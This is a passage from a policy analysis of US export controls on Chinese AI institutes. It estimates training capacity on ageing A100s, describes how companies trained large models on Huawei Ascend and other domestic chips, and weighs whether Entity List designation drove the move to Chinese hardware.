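| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | 8 days |
| 70 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²³ | 78 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10 months |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 14 to 15 months |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | About 127 years |

Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so there is no firm figure for the largest training run of 2026, but it was probably larger than Grok 4's. The institute's chips are as fast as they were in 2021, when 1,000 of them made a respectable cluster, but the models the institute would have to match are now far larger.

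The stock also shrinks as chips break. Meta's record of training Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 gives an idea of how quickly. In 54 days, the company's 16,384 H100s caused 148 interruptions through faulty GPUs and 72 through faulty memory on the GPUs. As an annual rate, that is

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9 per cent.

If every such fault destroyed a chip and the institute could replace none of them, its stock would decline as follows.

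| Years without replacements | Chips left | Days to train the 70-billion-parameter example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 78 |
| 1 | 910 | 86 |
| 3 | 754 | 103 |
| 5 | 624 | 125 |

The losses are probably smaller, because a restart or a repair fixes many faults. If a third of the faults were permanent, about 860 chips would remain after five years. But Meta's chips were nearly new, whereas any A100 that reached China before the 2022 control is now at least four years old, and older chips may fail more often. Even temporary faults interrupt training. At Meta's rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips would have a fault about every four days, and each time the institute would have to restart the training run from its last saved copy.

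An unlisted institute could in principle replace its broken A100s one for one and stay close to 1,000, if suppliers still had any. At the pessimistic failure rate, a listed institute would lose about a quarter of its capacity in three years. This difference is the effect of the listing, and it matters, but it is much smaller than the disadvantage both institutes already have from using such an old chip.

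Old chips remain worth running because they are already paid for. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, so 1,000 of them use about 750,000 kilowatt-hours in 78 days, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. Even at 1 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 750,000 yuan, while renting H200s inside China for the same training run costs about 6.6 million yuan.

The chips are also useful for running models that others have trained. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total and takes up about 1,340 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Three servers with eight 80-gigabyte A100s each have 1,920 gigabytes of memory, enough for the model and some working space. An institute with 1,000 A100s could run about 40 copies at once to test the model or generate training data on a large scale.

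With 1,000 lawfully imported A100s, a listed institute could therefore fine-tune large open-weight models, train small ones from scratch and run experiments until about 2030, if it can keep most of the chips working. It could also train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, but only by giving up nearly all its other work for most of a year. Even in 2025, 1,000 A100s were far too few to train a model that could compete with the largest ones. An institute with only V100s is worse off, since 1,000 of them would need more than six months for the 70-billion-parameter example.

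## Training large models on Huawei Ascend and other Chinese chips

An institute that cannot replace its ageing A100s can buy Chinese accelerators, most often Huawei's Ascend chips, although BIS presumes their makers broke US export rules. By late 2026 Chinese companies had pretrained models with hundreds of billions of parameters on thousands of these chips. To do this, a team has to replace most of the software between the model and the chip, often change the model's design, and check that the model still learns properly. In one well-documented case, this work made the same chips almost three times as fast.

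How hard it is to use Chinese chips depends a lot on the task. Running a finished model (inference) may take only a few servers, and if one fails, the user can ask again. Training requires hundreds or thousands of chips to work in step for weeks. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported in June that Chinese chipmakers were doing well in inference but struggling with training. Training ranges from pretraining, which starts with random parameters and uses trillions of tokens, to fine-tuning, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing. A company that says it trained a model on Chinese chips may mean either.

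### The Ascend 910C and the H200

Huawei's 910C contains two dies in one package. The memory figures in the table come from *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms with AI chips, and the speed and link figures come from Huawei's 2025 description of its CloudMatrix384 system.

| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H200 | 910C as a share of H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak (trillion operations a second) | About 752 | About 990 | 76% |
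| Memory (GB) | 128 | 141 | 91% |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,200 | 4,800 | 67% |
| Links to nearby chips, both directions (GB/s) | About 780 | 900 | 87% |

The 910C's computing power under the EAR's measure is

TPP = 752 × 16 ≈ 12,000,

about three-quarters of the H200's. In practice the gap can be wider. Software generally treats the two dies as separate devices with 64 gigabytes each, so a team has to cut a large model into more pieces than it would on H200s. Number formats matter too. The H200 works twice as fast with 8-bit floating-point numbers as with 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of V3's training. The 910C's fast 8-bit mode handles only integers, which suit inference better than training.

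Huawei's newer designs address this. Its September 2025 roadmap included the Ascend 950DT, due in late 2026, with 144 gigabytes of memory and a speed of 1,000 trillion 8-bit floating-point operations a second, about half the H200's speed in the same format. A year later, The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported that Huawei wanted Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model. The large training runs described below used older Ascends.

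### From CUDA to CANN

PyTorch runs each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, by calling a kernel, a small program written for the chip. The kernels come from CUDA and its libraries on Nvidia hardware, and from CANN on Ascend. CANN is Huawei's software package, which includes ready-made operations, a compiler and the software that runs the operations.

A team can keep PyTorch and add a Huawei extension called torch_npu, which translates PyTorch's operations into CANN kernels. Another Huawei library, HCCL, then replaces Nvidia's NCCL for exchanging data between chips, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026). Or the team can rewrite its program for MindSpore, Huawei's counterpart to PyTorch. China Telecom chose MindSpore for its recent models, while Huawei's Pangu team used Megatron, a training framework from Nvidia, with Huawei's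 additions.

Translation works well for common operations, but newer ones may have no Ascend kernel or only a slow one. A researcher can usually build the missing operation out of simpler ones, but the chip then writes each intermediate result to memory and reads it back. A fused kernel avoids this by combining the steps. *cmHC* (2026) reports that a fused kernel for an operation in a recent model design ran 4.25 to 4.85 times as fast on the 910C as the MindSpore version made of simple operations. That speedup is for one operation in the forward pass, so the gain for a whole training run would be much smaller.

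Some convenient tools are unavailable on Ascend chips. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter Huawei model on eight Ascend 910Bs, the generation before the 910C. The researchers had to switch off torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimiser, because it did not support the chips. Such gaps affect small teams more than Huawei, which has more people who can write kernels.

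*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports how computing time was spent during further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910Cs. Each Ascend core has a "cube" unit for multiplying matrices and "vector" units for most other arithmetic. The cube units were busy more than 90 per cent of the time during ordinary matrix multiplications. DeepSeek's sparse attention, which picks out the relevant parts of a long text, took about a quarter of the computing time, but left the arithmetic units mostly idle while the chip fetched scattered pieces of data.

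### Designing a model for the chip

A team that pretrains its own model can choose a design that suits the hardware. Ascend's cube unit multiplies blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, so Huawei's engineers recommend matrix dimensions that are multiples of 256, which still divide evenly into these blocks after the team splits the matrices among several chips. For *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), they simulated about 10,000 designs and chose one with 61 layers, each 7,680 numbers wide. In the simulation, this design trained nearly 15 per cent faster than one with 66 layers of the same width.

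China Telecom's engineers similarly found that fewer, wider layers suited the chip better for their Xing 4 models. *TeleChat to Xing4* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a design with 45 wider layers trained about 10 per cent faster than one with 60 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. Each layer adds small operations that the cube unit cannot speed up, so having fewer layers reduces training time.

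The institute loses this freedom if it continues training a model that somebody else designed for Nvidia chips. It must then accept the model's shape and write better kernels, as the Shenzhen team did.

### Splitting the work

Memory determines how many pieces a model must be in. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameter itself, its latest correction and the optimiser's records. A model with 135 billion parameters therefore needs

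135 × 10⁹ × 16 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹² bytes,

or 2,200 gigabytes, before any working data. That fills at least 34 chips with 64 gigabytes each, but only 16 H200s. More pieces mean more communication.

Huawei's Pangu team trained a model of this size on 8,192 Ascends, as it describes in *Pangu Ultra* (2025). The eight chips in each server had fast direct links, but connections between servers ran at 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) a second. The team therefore split each layer among the eight chips of one server, where traffic is heaviest. It then divided the layers into eight consecutive stages on different servers, and ran 128 copies of the whole arrangement on different data:

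8 × 8 × 128 = 8,192 chips.

The stages work like an assembly line, so the later ones wait at the start of each training step and the earlier ones wait at the end. With p stages and m small batches of data passing through them, the idle share is

(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m).

Each step used 2,048 text sequences, or 16 for each copy, which gives an idle share of 7 ÷ (7 + 16) ≈ 30 per cent. The team cut this to 7 ÷ (7 + 6 × 16) ≈ 6.8 per cent by giving every chip six thin slices of the model from different depths, so that work reached the last chip sooner. With this schedule and careful balancing, the cluster reached an MFU of about 43 per cent. Fused kernels, faster handling of long texts and other changes raised it to 52 per cent, which cuts the time for the same run by about a sixth.

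Huawei's newer systems make some of this unnecessary. A CloudMatrix384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips through one fast network. Hu and colleagues used systems of this kind to train without pipeline parallelism, instead spreading each layer's parameters over more chips, which fetch them from one another when needed. On 1,024 processors, the time for a training step fell from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. The paper's abstract reports a 16.1 per cent gain in throughput, slightly more than these times imply. Even with fast links, communication accounted for 52 per cent of the devices' working time in the Shenzhen team's first set-up.

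Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE*, found that a power-saving feature of the Ascend chip was slowing their training. Their model used many very short operations, which the firmware treated as idle time, so it lowered the clock speed. Correcting this raised throughput by 25 to 30 per cent on 4,096 chips. Hu and colleagues later reserved some processor cores in each server for training and moved background tasks to others. This gained 1 to 2 per cent on 512 accelerators but 5 to 10 per cent on 8,192, because more chips wait for the slowest one on a larger cluster. An institute with a few hundred Ascends would lose less to background tasks, but a firmware fault could slow its training just as much.

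### Recovering from failures

After a chip fails, the team has to go back to the last saved copy of the model and repeat the lost steps. Frequent saving reduces the lost work but itself takes time. A standard approximation for the best interval is

√(2 × time to save × average time between failures).

A cluster of 8,192 chips would have a fault about every 12 hours if GPU and memory faults occurred at the rate Meta recorded for its H100s in 2024. If saving a checkpoint takes one minute, the best interval between checkpoints is about 38 minutes, and saving and repeated work together take up about 5 per cent of the time. If the chips failed five times as often, the best interval would be 17 minutes, and saving and repeated work would take up about 12 per cent. Restarting thousands of chips after a fault adds to both percentages.

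A less reliable chip can still finish a training run, but the MFU of a typical training step doesn't include the interruptions. Meta counted faults by cause, but the main results of the Huawei and China Telecom papers include no such count. The Pangu team reported no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error, while training Pangu Ultra. This shows that the calculation was numerically stable, but chips may still have failed during the run.

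### Checking that the model learns the same way

Two correct programs can give slightly different results on different chips because computers round after each addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. A training run contains an enormous number of additions, and each chip groups them differently. Engineers have to distinguish the resulting harmless differences from real mistakes.

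Liu and colleagues began by checking individual operations. They ran each one on an ordinary processor, usually with 32-bit numbers, and treated that result as correct. The error they allowed on the Ascend depended on the number format and on how many additions the operation contained. For 32-bit numbers, it ranged from 0.0001 for fewer than 2,000 additions to 0.008 for 200,000. For 16-bit numbers, it ranged from 0.004 to 0.2.

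The engineers then compared whole models, starting with a tiny model on a single chip and using the same parameters, data and settings on both platforms. If the loss (the model's prediction error) differed at the start, the fault was probably in the forward calculation. If it began to differ after the first update, they checked the corrections or the optimiser. Once the two platforms matched on the small model, they added chips and parameters until a difference appeared.

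Engineers used this procedure to catch a serious error before one large run on thousands of chips. The initial loss matched on both platforms, but the training curves diverged. The engineers compared intermediate values and found that the two frameworks applied weight decay, a gradual shrinking of the parameters, differently. Without the comparison, they might have blamed the chips or the data, perhaps after weeks of training.

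Published comparisons suggest that well-ported models perform very similarly to those trained on Nvidia chips. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which covers Ant Group's Ling 2.0 models, reports that loss on Nvidia's Hopper chips and on other chips differed by an average of no more than one-thousandth. The paper does not name the other chips in this comparison, so they may not all be Chinese. *MindVL* (2025) compares training software for Ascend with frameworks used on Nvidia chips, and the resulting image-and-text models scored within 1.5 points of each other on general benchmarks.

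### What the institutes have trained

Peng Cheng Laboratory has trained on Ascends since at least 2021, when it and Huawei presented PanGu-α, a Chinese language model. They trained the largest version, with 200 billion parameters, on 2,048 Ascend 910s using MindSpore. It saw only about 40 billion tokens, so the run took roughly

6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10⁹) = 4.8 × 10²² operations,

about 6 per cent of what the 70-billion-parameter example needs. The laboratory thus showed early on that it could spread a very large model over thousands of Chinese chips, but it did not train that model for long.

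BAAI has published the most direct comparison between Nvidia and a Chinese alternative. It trained RoboBrain 2.5, an 8-billion-parameter model that helps robots judge space and plan movements, once on Nvidia GPUs and once on Moore Threads GPUs. According to *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026), both versions had the same architecture and used 8.3 million training samples in the first stage and 4.1 million in the second. Their final losses differed by no more than 0.62 per cent. The table gives some of the results.

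| Test | Nvidia version | Moore Threads version |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five 2D spatial tests | 75.82 | 75.82 |
| Matching points between views (CrossPoint) | 75.40 | 76.30 |
| Measuring in 3D (MSMU) | 64.17 | 61.66 |
| Estimating sizes and distances (Q-Spatial) | 73.53 | 78.31 |
| Complete movement paths (TraceSpatial) | 44 | 36 |
| Path error (VABench-V; lower is better) | 0.1281 | 0.1189 |

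Neither version is consistently better. Nvidia's largest lead is on complete movement paths, but the use of whole-number scores suggests a test of about 100 items, and a difference of eight on so few items could easily be chance. Small differences in the settings may also have contributed. On Moore Threads, BAAI used a longer warm-up (the period in which the learning rate rises) for the first stage, and no warm-up or weight decay for the second. With only one run on each platform, the effect of the chip cannot be separated from the effects of these changes and chance.

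It is less clear how much performance is lost by switching. BAAI used 512 Nvidia GPUs and 1,024 from Moore Threads, but did not publish the training time alongside these numbers. Each Moore Threads chip did half as much work per hour as an Nvidia GPU if both runs took equally long, and a quarter as much if the Moore Threads run took twice as long. BAAI was also further training an existing vision-language model, not pretraining one from scratch.

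BAAI ran the Moore Threads version with FlagScale, part of its FlagOS software for using chips from different makers. In March 2026, it tested FlagOS with three models on six types of chip. Such software would be especially useful to an institute on the Entity List that has to combine whatever chips it can get.

The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained SpikingBrain, a family of models inspired by how nerve cells fire, on chips from another domestic supplier, MetaX. The 7-billion-parameter version reached a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 23.4 per cent on a cluster of MetaX C550s, against 25.8 per cent on Nvidia A800s with the work divided the same way, according to *SpikingBrain* (2025). Training ran for more than two weeks without interruption, rare published evidence of a Chinese chip's reliability.

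MFU measures each chip against its own peak, so these two percentages do not by themselves give the difference in speed. Each C550 apparently processed 1,558 tokens a second, or

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 1,558 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹³ operations.

An A800 running at 25.8 per cent of its peak of 312 trillion floating-point operations per second delivers about 80 trillion. The MetaX chip was therefore about 80 per cent as fast as the A800, an export version of a chip from 2020. SpikingBrain also avoided pretraining from scratch. Its successor paper, *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), explains that the first version used a conversion method compatible with existing language models, which saves most of the compute needed for pretraining.

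### Large runs by companies

Companies have pretrained much larger models on Chinese chips than BAAI or the Institute of Automation have. The table also includes the Shenzhen institute's post-training work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Ascend chips | Type of training | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | 135 | 8,192 | Pretraining | 52% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | 718 | About 6,000 | Pretraining | 30% |
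| TeleChat3-MoE, largest version (2025) | 1,119 | 8,192 | Pretraining | "High" |
| Xing 4 (2026) | 285 | 8,192 | Pretraining | Step times instead |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1,600 | About 1,000 | Post-training | 34% |

Pangu Ultra uses all its parameters for every token and trained on 13.2 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took

6 × (135 × 10⁹) × (13.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is more than three times the compute used in DeepSeek-V3's main training run. If each chip had a 16-bit peak of 320 trillion operations a second, training took the cluster about three months. This is strong evidence that Ascend chips can handle large-scale pretraining, but it comes from Huawei, which makes the chips and could draw on help from the engineers who wrote CANN.

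The other models in the table activate only some of their parameters for each token, so data moves between chips in less predictable patterns. This helps explain Pangu Ultra MoE's lower MFU. Huawei's baseline MFU for that model was 18.9 per cent on about 4,000 chips, and improvements to communication, memory use and load balancing raised it to 30 per cent on about 6,000. The larger cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second. At that rate, it would take 117 days to process the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3.

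Huawei's result can be compared with DeepSeek's because Pangu Ultra MoE activates about 39 billion parameters per token and DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion. DeepSeek's 2.66 million chip-hours work out to about 1,540 tokens a second per H800, compared with about 240 per Ascend for Huawei. Each H800 therefore processed about six times as many tokens a second as each Ascend, although the two clusters look similarly efficient by MFU alone. The comparison is rough, since DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic and the teams may have trained on texts of different lengths. Huawei also based its design on the 910B, and the two-die 910C should do considerably better.

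Xing 4, the newest of the large pretraining runs, used 910Cs. Hu and colleagues report step times and relative gains, from which one can calculate a training speed. On the 1,024-processor test cluster, each step took 31.8 seconds and covered 16 sequences of 262,144 tokens, or about 132,000 tokens a second. A cluster eight times as large would need about 110 days to train on 10 trillion tokens if speed scaled in proportion to size. Teams usually do most of their pretraining on much shorter sequences, which take less computation per token, so the real run may have been faster.

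China Telecom first released a smaller Xing 4 model with 29 billion parameters. It has since published the weights of the 285-billion-parameter model as Xing4.1-Preview, according to *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026). Outsiders can now test the model's quality, but they can't tell from the weights how many chip-hours or failed attempts training took.

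### The value of good software

The Shenzhen project is the most relevant precedent because an institute is more likely to own 1,000 Ascends than 8,000. In June 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reported a Shenzhen government statement that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's model. The statement probably refers to the same project.

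The Shenzhen team started with a published training recipe, which gave an MFU of 11.67 per cent. The team then changed how it divided the model among the chips, moved some work between the Ascends and the ordinary processors, and wrote faster kernels with the help of an AI agent called AuraKernel. These changes raised the MFU to 34.22 per cent. The next table shows how long 1,000 910Cs would take to train the 70-billion-parameter example at different levels of efficiency.

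| MFU | Where the level comes from | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 11.67% | Published recipe for DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 111 days |
| 34.22% | The same model after the Shenzhen team's changes | 38 days |
| 52% | Pangu Ultra, a model designed for Ascend | 25 days |

At 52 per cent utilisation, the 910Cs would match 1,000 H200s at the 40 per cent assumed earlier. The example model uses all its parameters for every token, as Pangu Ultra does, so it should be easier to run efficiently than DeepSeek's model. But an ordinary institute may not have Huawei's expertise, and its utilisation on a new design could easily start near the bottom of the table. Software quality affects training speed more than the difference in peak speed between the two chips does.

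Published code reduces this disadvantage. TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) reported in September that Huawei had released the code for every main training stage of a recent model. An institute willing to use a similar architecture can start from that code. AI agents that write and test kernels should also make the work cheaper, since few programmers know Ascend well.

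Post-training is a realistic goal for such a cluster. The Shenzhen team post-trained the model for operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and allocating resources, and raised its average score on four tests in the field from 70.16 to 77.33 per cent. Post-training took far less computing than repeating DeepSeek's pretraining would have.

### iFlytek, Zhipu and DeepSeek

iFlytek, the listed speech and language company, has given one of the few public estimates of how long the switch takes to pay off. In 2025 its executives told reporters that the Ascend 910B had reached only about 20 per cent of the efficiency of Nvidia's hardware when the company began training reasoning models on it. Joint work with Huawei raised this to nearly 80 per cent within months. The company did not publish the model size, the Nvidia chip or the method behind these percentages, so they cannot be compared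 with an MFU. They do fit the Shenzhen team's experience of a very slow start followed by a large improvement.

Zhipu released its image generator GLM-Image in January 2026 and said it had done all the training on Ascend chips with MindSpore. But one part of GLM-Image began as GLM-4-9B, an older Zhipu language model. Zhipu's claim covers the training that turned this model into an image generator and does not establish which chips the original model was trained on. Developers can also train on data generated by models that ran on Nvidia chips. In *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, Shen (2026) reported in June that a growing number of Chinese laboratories were experimenting with moving the earlier phases of training to domestic chips, which suggests that many had so far moved only the later phases.

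Companies seldom announce failed training runs. The best-known failure was reported by the Financial Times in August 2025, citing unnamed sources. According to the report, Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Ascends, but persistent technical problems kept it from completing a successful training run, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its offices. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. Because DeepSeek had some of China's best engineers for this work, Huawei's published efficiency figures may not carry over to a small institute's own model.

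DeepSeek may soon try again to train a model on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a 3 November report in STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, that the company intends to use them for its next generation. A plan is much weaker evidence than a finished model. But DeepSeek published the chip-hours for V3 on Nvidia hardware, and if it does the same for V5, outsiders will have a much better measure of how the switch affects the compute needed for training than Huawei's MFU figures provide.

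## Whether listing is what moves institutes to Chinese chips

Many accounts of Chinese AI treat the move to Ascend and other Chinese accelerators as something the Entity List forced on the institutes. Set out as an argument, the claim has three premises:

1. Listed institutes lost access to Nvidia chips.
2. Listing caused the loss.
3. Without it, the institutes would have stayed with Nvidia.

Each of these claims is at best partly true for the AI institutes listed since 2022. The argument fits an older case, the TianHe-2 supercomputer, much better.

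### Nvidia chips after a listing

BAAI was still releasing models trained on Nvidia chips more than nine months after its listing. On 9 January 2026 it released versions of *RoboBrain 2.5* trained on Nvidia and Moore Threads chips, with sample code that loads the Nvidia version. The sample code is a minor detail, since either version can run on other hardware, but BAAI was not hiding its use of Nvidia chips or treating that version as outdated.

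Listed universities have also kept buying Nvidia chips. Northwestern Polytechnical was listed 25 years before it bought two H200s in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

The institutes can no longer lawfully buy advanced Nvidia chips from abroad, which limits the scale at which they can work. BAAI trained its Nvidia version on 512 GPUs, which it may have owned before the listing or rented. Northwestern Polytechnical's largest known order of 2026 was for about 24 chips. A listed institute can apparently still use Nvidia hardware for experiments and medium-sized models, but it would have much more trouble adding several thousand new chips.

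### Which restriction came first

The countrywide chip controls of October 2022 came before most of the AI institutes' listings. BIS listed Peng Cheng Laboratory 27 months after the controls and BAAI 29 months after, so neither listing can have caused the institutes to lose access to the A100 or H100.

The two effects are harder to separate for the Institute of Computing Technology, which BIS listed only two months after the controls.

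Listing kept the institutes from buying H20s in early 2025 and H200s for part of 2026, when unlisted buyers could get them. BAAI missed only 15 days of unrestricted H20 sales. The H200s were a more serious loss, but they reached China in 2026, after BAAI had trained on Moore Threads chips and years after Peng Cheng had built its Ascend cluster. Losing access to H200s therefore cannot explain why either institute moved to Chinese chips.

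### TianHe-2

For the supercomputing centres, by contrast, chip restrictions came before listing. NUDT built TianHe-2 for the Guangzhou centre with 48,000 Intel Xeon Phi accelerators and planned to upgrade it with newer Intel chips. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply the project. Intel applied, and the department refused. BIS listed NUDT and the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin in February 2015.

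NUDT then designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and replaced the Intel chips with it. The upgraded machine reached about 61 petaflops on the standard test for supercomputers, up from 34, but it arrived roughly two years later than planned. All three premises hold reasonably well in this case. NUDT lost access to the chips because the US government objected to it in particular, while other Chinese buyers could still import Xeon Phis. NUDT had also intended to keep using Intel.

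But a supercomputer centre in Wuxi, which BIS did not list until 2021, also adopted Chinese-designed processors at about the same time. Its Sunway TaihuLight, which has more than 40,000 of them, became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2016. The Chinese government had been funding domestic supercomputer processors for years, so NUDT might eventually have switched without the refusal, though probably not in the middle of an upgrade.

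### Choosing Ascend early

The strongest evidence against the idea that institutes would have stayed with Nvidia if they had not been listed is Peng Cheng Laboratory, which moved to Ascend chips in 2020, before even the countrywide controls. The Institute of Automation, which is apparently unlisted, trained its Zidong Taichu model on Ascend chips in 2021.

US policy may still have influenced both decisions. BIS had listed Huawei in May 2019, which showed anyone planning a large Chinese computer how quickly American supplies might stop. Huawei also had a strong reason to find partners for its new chips, and Peng Cheng was a state laboratory in Huawei's home city. The early dates do, however, rule out a listing of the laboratory itself as the cause.

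### Beijing's own orders

The Chinese government has since given institutes reasons to avoid Nvidia chips whether or not the institutes are on a US list. In summer 2025, regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in its H20 chip and urged companies to avoid it, especially for government work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

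That autumn, officials went further and told new data centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report carried in Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case, according to China Economic Review's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*. The Reuters report relies on two unnamed sources, but the order is consistent with past policy. StratNews Global's *China Orders State-Funded Data Centres To Use Domestic AI Chips* compares it with Beijing's earlier ban on products from the American memory maker Micron in critical infrastructure.

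Because the order covers "any state funds", it would apply to a new data centre that Peng Cheng Laboratory or BAAI built with public money, just as it would for an unlisted state laboratory. It is less clear whether the order covers a few servers in an existing machine room or time rented from a private cloud company. Public universities were still buying Nvidia chips in October 2026, which suggests that officials do not apply it to every small purchase.

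Beijing relaxed its restrictions on buying H200s in July 2026, mainly for companies. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers if they explained how many they needed and why. The total was likely to be below 200,000. Officials had restricted imports partly to protect Chinese chipmakers and partly over security fears, but relented because demand for computing was so high. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency.

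Even then, most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

The longer-term plans still favour Chinese suppliers. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft five-year plan for a national network of data centres with 80 per cent domestic technology. Foreign products could make up to a fifth of the total, or about $59 billion if the share is by value, but they need not include any accelerators. The order on state-funded data centres apparently remained in force in November 2026, when *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) described it as a ban Beijing had imposed a year earlier.

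If BIS had removed BAAI from the Entity List in early December 2026, BAAI's next large cluster would almost certainly still have used Chinese accelerators. Nvidia was no longer shipping H200s to China, Blackwell chips would still have faced a presumption of denial, and BAAI would have needed an exception from Beijing to put either in a new state-funded data centre. Removal would have let suppliers again send BAAI gaming cards, server processors, network switches and replacement parts on the same terms as other Chinese buyers.

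### BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Comparing BAAI with a similar unlisted institute is another way to look for an effect of listing. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a reasonable choice because, like BAAI, it has government backing and publishes large open models, but it apparently remained unlisted in late 2026. The table shows the hardware that the two institutes or their researchers have named in papers and releases.

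| | BAAI (listed March 2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory (unlisted) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips, before March 2025 | 128 A100s for EVA (2022) | 640 A100s for the first stage of InternVL, an image-and-text model (2023) |
| Chinese chips, before March 2025 | One version of AquilaCode, a programming model, trained on Iluvatar CoreX chips (2023) | DeepLink, software that connects training programs to Chinese chips (2023) |
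| Nvidia chips, after March 2025 | 512 GPUs for one version of RoboBrain 2.5 (released in 2026) | H800s as the comparison in tests of its XTuner training software (2025) |
| Chinese chips, after March 2025 | 1,024 Moore Threads GPUs for the other version | Ascends in the same tests |

The two institutes look very similar. Before March 2025, both used Nvidia chips for important models and had already begun working with Chinese chips. BAAI released AquilaCode in Nvidia and Chinese-chip versions in 2023, almost two years before its listing, so the pair of RoboBrain models continued an old practice. After March 2025, both institutes still had Nvidia hardware and put more work into Chinese chips. Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with Huawei's engineers on XTuner and reported faster training of large models on Ascend systems than on H800s.

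This is weak evidence, because it covers only two institutes and a handful of projects that happened to name their hardware. Some models released after March 2025 may have used chips bought years earlier. The comparison can't rule out a moderate effect, such as BAAI moving to Chinese chips a year sooner than it otherwise would have. But it shows that an institute can move to Chinese chips in much the same way without being listed.

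There appears to be no published quantitative study of how listing changes the hardware an institute uses or the research it produces. One could be done by recording the chips named in papers from many listed and unlisted institutes over several years. The estimated effect would be

(change at listed institutes) − (change at unlisted institutes).

If the share of papers naming Chinese chips rose from 10 to 40 per cent at listed institutes and from 10 to 35 per cent at unlisted ones, listing would account for

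(40 − 10) − (35 − 10) = 5 percentage points,

and the other 25 would reflect pressures that affect everybody. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a sharp rise at the listed institutes alone would prove little.

Even a large study would have two serious problems. First, researchers at a listed institute have a reason to stop naming Nvidia chips in their papers, which would make the institute seem to have switched to Chinese chips even if it still used Nvidia's. Second, unlisted institutes may also buy Chinese chips because they fear being listed next, so comparing them with listed institutes would understate the effect of listing.

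### What Zhipu told investors

The AI company Zhipu has described the effects of being listed in more detail than any of the institutes. BIS listed it and nine subsidiaries on 16 January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research, according to the Federal Register (2025). Their entries cover all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial, but have no footnote 4. Zhipu's position is therefore closer to Peng Cheng's than to BAAI's.

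Zhipu immediately said that being added to the Entity List would have no substantial impact on its business, TechCentral reported. It repeated this in late 2025 in the draft prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale. Zhipu said there that it "did not rely on any EAR item" between 2022 and mid-2025, so its Entity List status had done no material harm, and that its directors expected none in the near future. This is better evidence than a social media statement because directors can be liable for false statements in a prospectus. But Zhipu was trying to sell shares, and the forecast assumed that the US would not widen its restrictions.

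The statement about EAR items seems inconsistent with Zhipu and Tsinghua's training of the language model GLM-130B in 2022, which used 96 servers with eight A100s each, because the A100 is subject to the EAR. The most likely explanation is that Zhipu counted only items it received itself. It depends on other companies for computing, and rented computing time is not an EAR item. This may not fully explain the statement, because Zhipu also reported buying some computing hardware.

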